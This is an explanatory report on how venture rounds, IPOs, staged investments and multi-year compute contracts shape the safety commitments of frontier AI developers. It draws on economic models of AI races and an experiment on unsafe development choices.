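# How large investments in leading AI developers affect their safety constraints

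## Who pays for frontier AI, and what is meant to restrain it

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. This report refers throughout to five American ones: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Their models cost billions of dollars to train. All five have published promises about how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and governments have begun to set rules for the companies.

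People disagree about how the money affects those promises and rules. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that a stock market listing may cloud safety decisions, such as whether to hold back a risky model. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company's listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing."

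### Why the labs need outside money

The main cost is compute, which includes the specialized chips and data centers that train the models and run them for customers. A lab pays for each generation of models before that generation has earned anything. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers. The company spent about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

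Revenue still covered both of those sums, but it less clearly covers the computing that Anthropic has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. A full year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the obligations due, even before salaries. Revenue has been growing very fast, though, so a flat year is a pessimistic assumption. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and as Kahn pointed out, many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Outside money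 covers the period between ordering computing capacity and selling what runs on it.

OpenAI's gap is wider. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. OpenAI (2026) justified spending ahead of income by describing a loop in which more compute produces better models, better models make better products, and the products bring in revenue that buys more compute. That may be right, but someone has to fund the compute before the revenue arrives.

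Google and Meta fund their labs mainly from their own businesses, especially advertising. Outside investors don't buy stakes in the labs or set them milestones, so investor pressure comes from the parent companies' shareholders. However, Google has also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### The forms the money takes

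In a venture round, a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at a price they negotiate. That price implies a valuation for the whole company, which people usually quote "post-money", meaning with the new cash included. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion three months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Adding this round to the earlier announcements would therefore count that $15 billion twice.

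OpenAI's largest round closed on March 31, 2026, when the company announced $122 billion of what it called "committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion. (Some reports give $730 billion, the valuation before the new money.) It returned to private investors in the autumn, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) covered the first payment, of $11 billion, in early November. A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the running total at $15 billion, citing CNBC. People close to the deal expected the round to total up to $20 billion, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's.

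Cloud and chip companies tend to invest differently, by promising up to a stated sum (an investment commitment) and paying it in stages (tranches) that fall due on a set date or when the lab meets a condition. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI, to be paid as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of new computing capacity into use (Fortune, 2025). The pledge was a letter of intent, which states plans but is not a contract to pay. Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic was also to be paid in stages, with $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction from press reports.

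Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic after its listing. They also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with those models, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. A delay at Anthropic could therefore hurt them as shareholders and suppliers but help them as rivals. It is not clear which effect would be larger.

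The third form is debt, which the borrower must repay whether or not the models succeed. Anthropic has an unusual agreement with the chip company Broadcom for up to $42 billion in notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found it among the contracts that Anthropic published with its share sale. The notes only cover the rent on chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, so Anthropic never receives the borrowed money itself. Interest of 9% a year is added to the balance, and the contract rules out any payment in cash. OpenAI has a more ordinary arrangement, a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion that it had not used as of March.

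Since June 2026 the labs have also sold shares to the public. SpaceX was the first. Its listing raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $85.7 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Those buyers paid for rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so the price is a poor measure of what they think the lab is worth.

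Anthropic followed on November 18, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale came to a record $81.3 billion, the figure in most headlines. Two days later, Anthropic announced that the banks had bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the stock, so roughly $91.6 billion went to the company before fees. Anthropic also sold $26 billion in shares to seven companies in a private placement, a sale outside the public offering. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) observed that all seven are Anthropic's suppliers.

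OpenAI filed preliminary listing papers in June but then postponed its plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

The table below covers financings and pledges above $50 billion, with OpenAI's November round and Anthropic's placement added because they are the most recent.

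| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sept 2025 | Up to $100bn (letter of intent) | – | Nvidia | Fortune |
| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | $122bn committed | $852bn | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Anthropic |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | June 2026 | $75bn; $85.7bn with extra shares | No separate price for xAI | Public buyers | Inquisitr |
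| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | $15bn by Nov 12; up to $20bn expected | $1.25tn | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia | 24/7 Wall St.; 金融界 |
| Anthropic, listing | Nov 2026 | $81.3bn; $93.5bn with extra shares | About $1.5tn | Public buyers | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, placement | Nov 2026 | $26bn | About $1.5tn | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC Partners | EconoTimes |

### What a headline sum contains

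Amazon's investment in OpenAI is useful to examine because Amazon had to describe it to the US securities regulator. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion initially and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met."

According to the contracts, which GeekWire read, Amazon had to pay the $15 billion by March 31. It could pay the other $35 billion whenever it liked, but had to pay only if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a milestone blacked out of the public version was met. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the obligation would lapse. It would also lapse if a separate collaboration agreement between the two companies ended, and that agreement is not public.

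On the day OpenAI announced its $122 billion in funding, $35 billion of the total still depended on conditions attached to Amazon's investment. OpenAI therefore had at most $87 billion, and possibly less, because other investors may also have been paying in stages.

When OpenAI took Amazon's investment, it also agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years and to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own chips. The added purchases average $12.5 billion a year, so four years of them would equal the entire investment. Much of the new capital was therefore committed from the start. The purchases are not a refund, because OpenAI gets computing capacity that it needs and would have to buy from someone, and Amazon has to build the data centers.

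Amazon paid the conditional part of its OpenAI investment sooner than the contract required. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, so either it had met the secret milestone or Amazon had chosen to pay anyway. Amazon did not say which.

Anthropic's money circulates in much the same way, on a larger scale. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all shareholders, at least $276.2 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), compared with a cloud contract of at least $110 billion. A contract for a set amount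 of computing capacity over several years is called a compute commitment.

### Four kinds of restraint

The oldest restraint is the one the labs write for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, typically help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta and xAI have published their own. The strictest frameworks include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safeguards are not in place. A company can also promise restraint outside any framework, as Amodei did on the day of the listing when he pledged to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe."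 In either case, the company usually judges for itself whether it has kept the promise, and it can rewrite the promise.

Corporate control structures influence the people who make a company's decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance returns to shareholders against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can appoint four of its seven directors. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit foundation above it. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes, and Musk controls SpaceX. In principle, any of these arrangements could let someone turn down a profitable release, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's were designed with that in mind.

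A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus (form S-1) that includes a list of risks, and must keep reporting afterwards. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from advanced AI that companies develop or deploy irresponsibly. Disclosure duties don't forbid anything, so such a warning restrains the company only if a reader acts on it by selling shares, suing, or questioning it. US rules also let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and not material to investors, and Rijo found that the revenue targets behind Google's funding of Anthropic were among the terms removed. A private company has to disclose much less, which is why OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through a journalist.

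Governments supply the fourth kind, either through laws, such as those American states have passed for frontier developers, or through voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord. A law can carry fines and a regulator can demand documents, whereas a company can usually withdraw from an accord it has signed. Governments also examine the financing. The US Federal Trade Commission was already examining big technology companies' AI deals at the time of OpenAI's November round, as 24/7 Wall St. noted. But the commission usually focuses on competition, and a deal that doesn't harm competition can still push a lab to hurry.

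### Telling a constraint from a formality

A measure constrains a company if, without it, the company would have made a different decision about training, release or spending. This is a better test than counting documents, which all four kinds of measure produce. If a company complies with a measure, even scrupulously, but its development plans stay the same, it has absorbed the measure. Suppose a lab must test a model for six weeks before release. If it would otherwise have released the model after two weeks, the rule delays release by four weeks, but if it would have tested for six weeks anyway, it has absorbed the rule, however good the tests are.

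A measure passes this test if it changes a single decision, so it can pass and still constrain a company far too little. A company that absorbs a rule without changing any decisions isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because a careful company would already be doing what a sensible rule requires.

The test is hard to apply from outside because it compares what a company did with what it would have done otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Insiders may know the alternative plan but have reasons to misrepresent it. A lab that releases a model late because it ran short of chips can look better by attributing the delay to caution, and managers who overrule a safety review have reason not to disclose it. Most delays also have several causes. A measure can also stop a training run from ever being proposed, because engineers know the framework would block it. An outsider would see no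 cancelled run and wrongly classify the measure as absorbed.

Financial records are more exact than anything the labs publish about safety, but they can still leave the reason for a payment unclear. Amazon reported its payments to OpenAI to the nearest tenth of a billion dollars, yet outsiders can't tell what prompted the last $35 billion.

OpenAI's November funding round is one case where outsiders could see a change of plan. The company had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but it scaled the round back after AI shares fell sharply on the public markets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 金融界. The earlier plan, the later plan and a likely cause are all on record. Outsiders rarely see all three equivalents for a safety measure: a dated plan to train or release a model, a requirement that interfered with it, and the plan that replaced it.

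## How a larger commercial prize changes the choice between speed and safety

Outsiders rarely learn what a lab would have done without a particular safety rule or investor. Economists can avoid this problem by modeling a race in which they enlarge the prize (the commercial reward for the developer that finishes first), hold everything else constant, and calculate what each lab does. But the answer depends on assumptions about how labs make choices, and none of the models below is based on data about real labs' decisions.

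### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers still cite. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more caution slows the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level determines the outcome for everyone. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

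A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, as does every other team. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity" and mostly have in mind distrust between groups or nations. But e is the gap between winning and losing, so it can also represent the commercial prize.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. This would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up gains nothing by doing this as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

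With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.8, while doubling e lowers it to 0.2. A funding round could have either effect, by putting the leader further ahead or by making first place more valuable. Money for the runner-up would shrink the lead and make the leader less careful.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

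| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% chance of disaster | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, AI development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a result that surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Without that information, a team can't tell when cutting safety would help it win.

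Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, as the last column shows. But it lowers the chance when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Risk also falls when capability matters more relative to caution, because skipping precautions gives a team less of an advantage. If the two teams' capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, with e at 1 and everything public, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%.

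### Adding compute and time

In that model, the teams choose once and nothing takes any time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three identical labs over a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and each lab's total compute doubles every six months regardless of its choices.

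The danger at any moment, or hazard, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe (such as a loss of control over the AI) occurs if it hasn't already:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of merely having models at the current capability level, and it accumulates every month. The second term is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

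Slowing down therefore exposes the labs to danger for more months, but they know more about safety when they reach each new level. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. At full speed, the hazards add up to a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard, and Gan calls the required amount the hurdle. Three things raise it. Later profits are worth less, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. Then there is the hazard externality: a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss and ignores the other two. Finally, there is the contest for the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of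 a third. With N labs, the hurdle is:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In this formula, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (the contest sensitivity) measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value. If there are three labs, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, then discounting and the externality together contribute 0.75% a month and the contest contributes 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

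If a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that is best for them jointly, the prize no longer affects the choice, because one of them will win it whatever the pace. The externality no longer affects it either. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

On the 69-month path, the labs would put 0.06% of their compute into capability research, which is close to a halt. They would still finish within six years because their compute would keep doubling, to almost 3,000 times its starting level. Somebody would have to pay for the chips while the AI systems barely improved, but the model doesn't include a funder.

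### What fails to slow Gan's race

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, which raises its share from 50% to 75% and leaves none for serving customers. If the labs also follow a common rule on capability research, with the same share spent on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

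One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If a single lab drops to the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule achieves. That reduction isn't trivial, but it is discouraging for a company hoping that its own pause commitment will slow the race.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. The Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but the labs would then race faster, which would offset part of the reduction. Gan draws these conclusions from the Accord's text, not from what the companies did after signing.

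The main weakness of the model is that Gan's value for the contest sensitivity, κ, isn't based on any measurement. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research, then picks the κ that makes them do so. The 18 months is therefore an input rather than a finding, and the contest's large share of the hurdle mostly follows from that assumed speed. The 69 months doesn't depend on κ, but it does depend on the other assumptions about risk and compute.

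The contest's share of the danger is also less clear than the hurdle suggests. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between the 75% and 6% risks, but if Gan removes the externality first, removing the contest closes only 39% of it. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

If the chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but the comparison is loose because they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous. Still, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should put less weight on the prize as the cause of racing.

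The model also gives labs no income from customers during the takeoff period. A real lab that moved all its remaining compute into research would lose that income, so including it would probably make the labs in Gan's model race less hard.

### An example in which only the prize grows

In this example, each of Gan's three labs has $100 billion in value that it keeps whether or not it wins, unless there is a catastrophe. The example then adds a prize for the winner and changes nothing else. The dollar figures are invented, but the three cases match ones that Gan calculated.

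| Prize | Share of combined value (π) | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 25% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| $300bn | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| $900bn | 75% | 12% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Tripling the prize from $100 billion to $300 billion adds 26 percentage points of risk. Tripling it again adds only six, because the labs can put no more than 95% of their compute into capability research, with the other 5% fixed for safety.

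If the $100 billion that each lab keeps had tripled along with the prize, the choice between speed and safety would have stayed the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the two amounts. A boom that makes every lab more valuable therefore doesn't speed up this race unless it raises the value of first place proportionally more than that of the others. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months to May 2026, but that doesn't show how much of the increase came from investors expecting it to beat OpenAI and how much from them expecting several labs to succeed.

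### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and sticks to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions, and it rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up.

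What happens depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

In these formulas, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as the rival's capability grows. Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival always raced. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

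If safety progresses at half of top speed, α is 10% a year and β is 5%, the cutoffs are 2.5% and 5%. With a constant 4% annual risk of disaster above the threshold, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. If a larger reward for capability raises α to 15%, the cutoffs rise to 5% and 7.5%, and at the same 4% risk the firms can only settle into racing. Both cases assume that the firms discount future profits by more than 10% a year. A larger reward for capability can therefore end a working pacing arrangement, even though neither firm has become more reckless and the technology has not become more dangerous.

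Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new model for a while before deploying it, it can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for intermediate levels of risk, pacing collapses if this delay is too long. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers firms that would stop only if their rivals also stopped. When these firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will quit first.

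This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up, and respond. Labs make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the real situation, at least for transparency about unreleased AI models.

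### Cheaper compute and paying customers

Investors often supply compute as well as money, and cheaper compute can raise or lower risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a lab more likely to win but may make its system harder to secure. The model describes the technology with three numbers: α (how well safety improves with compute), β (how well performance improves with compute) and θ (how much harder safety becomes as performance rises). The α and β here are unrelated to those in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

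If a lab doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. Expensive compute therefore makes identical labs safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Researchers have studied how safety scales with compute much less than how performance does, so it is hard to say which case applies.

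Labs in this model weigh the cost of compute against what they stand to win or lose, so doubling both the prize and the loss from a disaster has the same effect as halving the price of compute. A larger prize could therefore make labs safer if the loss from a disaster grows with it and, as before, safety scales well. Gan's model can't produce this result because it fixes the share of compute that labs spend on safety.

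Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for a single lab, such as a discount from a cloud company. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can't compete and the subsidized lab can concentrate on safety. A small one can make the race more dangerous by improving the lab's performance without relieving the competitive pressure. Even a very large subsidy may not work if the lab wants powerful AI soon for its own sake.

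In the model, investors who care about safety should back the most careful lab only under certain conditions. Backing the more worried lab is better if it thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs' views differ only somewhat, backing the more worried one can backfire. When the careful lab is instead the one with more to lose from a disaster, subsidizing its rival is often better, because the rival would cut more corners if it fell behind. These results come from calculations at many test points rather than proofs, so there may be exceptions.

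*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more funding has mixed effects. In its model, firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the danger.

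Customers give labs another reason to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses. If the AI gives bad legal advice to one of a business's customers, for example, the business bears the cost. A safer AI model is therefore worth more to the business, and the AI company can charge more for it. In Tsoy's model, a larger market generally leads to more safety investment, or at least no less, while a larger prize has the opposite effect in Gan's model.

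But the AI company collects only part of the benefit, because the businesses bargain over the price. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the businesses pay by subscription and also do some safety training, and the returns to the AI company's safety data grow with the square root of the amount. By Tsoy's formulas, the AI company then invests a quarter as much in safety as would maximize the industry's total profit. The businesses, by contrast, tend to invest more in safety than is best for their joint profit, because they compete with each other.

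Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A lab could therefore give its customers fewer embarrassing answers every year and still race in the way Gan describes. Commercial success that comes from reliability is not evidence that a lab is cautious about catastrophic risks.

### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that decision-makers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further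 won 100 units of experimental money, while a single round paid at most 2.4 units.

Playing Unsafe also increased the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost everything they had earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings in the title come from exploratory analysis done after those predictions failed, so they deserve less confidence.

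The clearest of these findings is that players copied their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker and does not establish that it drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead was estimated to make another Unsafe move slightly more likely.

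The experiment also did not directly test the effect of a larger prize, because the prize was 100 units in every group. It had no hazard externality either, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results do support the idea that one competitor's corner-cutting encourages another's, even among people with little at stake.

### What new capital changes besides the prize

None of these models includes an investor as a player, so nobody in them can demand a faster release, replace a chief executive or refuse to pay for another year of safety work. In most of them, developers also can't run out of money. Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the labs in Gan's model receive their growing supply of compute for free.

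A real investment changes several parts of these models at once. It may enlarge the prize, which speeds up Gan's race. It buys compute, which has the uncertain effect Jensen and colleagues describe. It may widen a leader's advantage, which makes the leader safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or it may keep an extra competitor in the race. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Investment can also give rivals a stake in each other. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic wins, which lowers e.

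Cash reserves have the opposite effect from a larger prize, because they let a lab wait. A rough way to include them in Gan's formula is to add the risk of running out of money to the discount rate, since a bankrupt lab never collects its later profits. This ignores how a bankruptcy would affect the surviving rivals. With three labs, a prize worth 25% of their combined value, and a 1% chance each month that any given lab runs out of money, the discount rate becomes 1.25% a month and the racing hurdle is 7.5%.

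Suppose all three labs now raise enough money to remove that risk. If the new investment also lifts the prize's share to 40%, the hurdle falls to 6.75% and the labs slow down. If it lifts the share to 50%, the hurdle rises to 8.25% and they speed up. The break-even point is 45%, so a modest difference in how heavily investors bet on a single winner determines whether the same investment makes the labs more or less careful.

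## How funding terms and computing contracts raise the cost of delay

In Gan's model, labs get their computing power for free, however slowly they develop new AI systems. Real labs order theirs years ahead and have to pay on schedule, even if the AI system whose revenue was meant to cover the payments is not yet on sale.

### Why labs order so far ahead

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic must order its computing power years ahead, when it can only guess what sales the extra chips will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and it may be unable to pay if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so growth should be higher about nine times in ten. It isn't clear whether that scenario allows for Anthropic choosing to hold back a model.

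Ordering computing capacity late is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity that cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that this spending was one of two main reasons the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. A lab can therefore save money by signing multi-year contracts, but it gives up the freedom to cancel.

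Committing to computing capacity in advance works well while sales are growing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending 58 cents per dollar of revenue, largely because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered. But if sales stall, the lab still owes the same amount. Each new model has to sell well enough to cover capacity ordered before the model existed, and investors in the next funding round will look at the same sales figures. For every week that a lab holds a model back, it loses a week of those sales and still has to pay for the capacity.

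### What a lab can cancel

If Anthropic spends less than its agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It has a similar contract with Microsoft. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Holding back a model for safety reasons would not release Anthropic from any of them. Sean calculated that the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or $8.4 billion over 90 days, if spread evenly over the length of the contracts.

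SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are easier to leave. They are worth up to $120.5 billion in total, and Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. From early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, as Zinner found in the prospectus. But even if Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day delay, it would owe about $9 billion.

Much less is public about OpenAI's contract terms than about Anthropic's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, at face value. It classed about two-thirds of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. OpenAI may be as committed as Anthropic, or may be able to cancel much of what it has announced.

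If a lab's parent company owns the chips, it could in principle rent out the computing capacity that a delayed model leaves unused. Google and SpaceX, for example, already rent capacity to Anthropic. The parent company would still have to pay to build the data centers.

### Money that arrives in stages

Some investors release part of their investment only when the lab meets a condition, which can give the lab another deadline. How strongly this arrangement rewards speed depends on what the condition measures.

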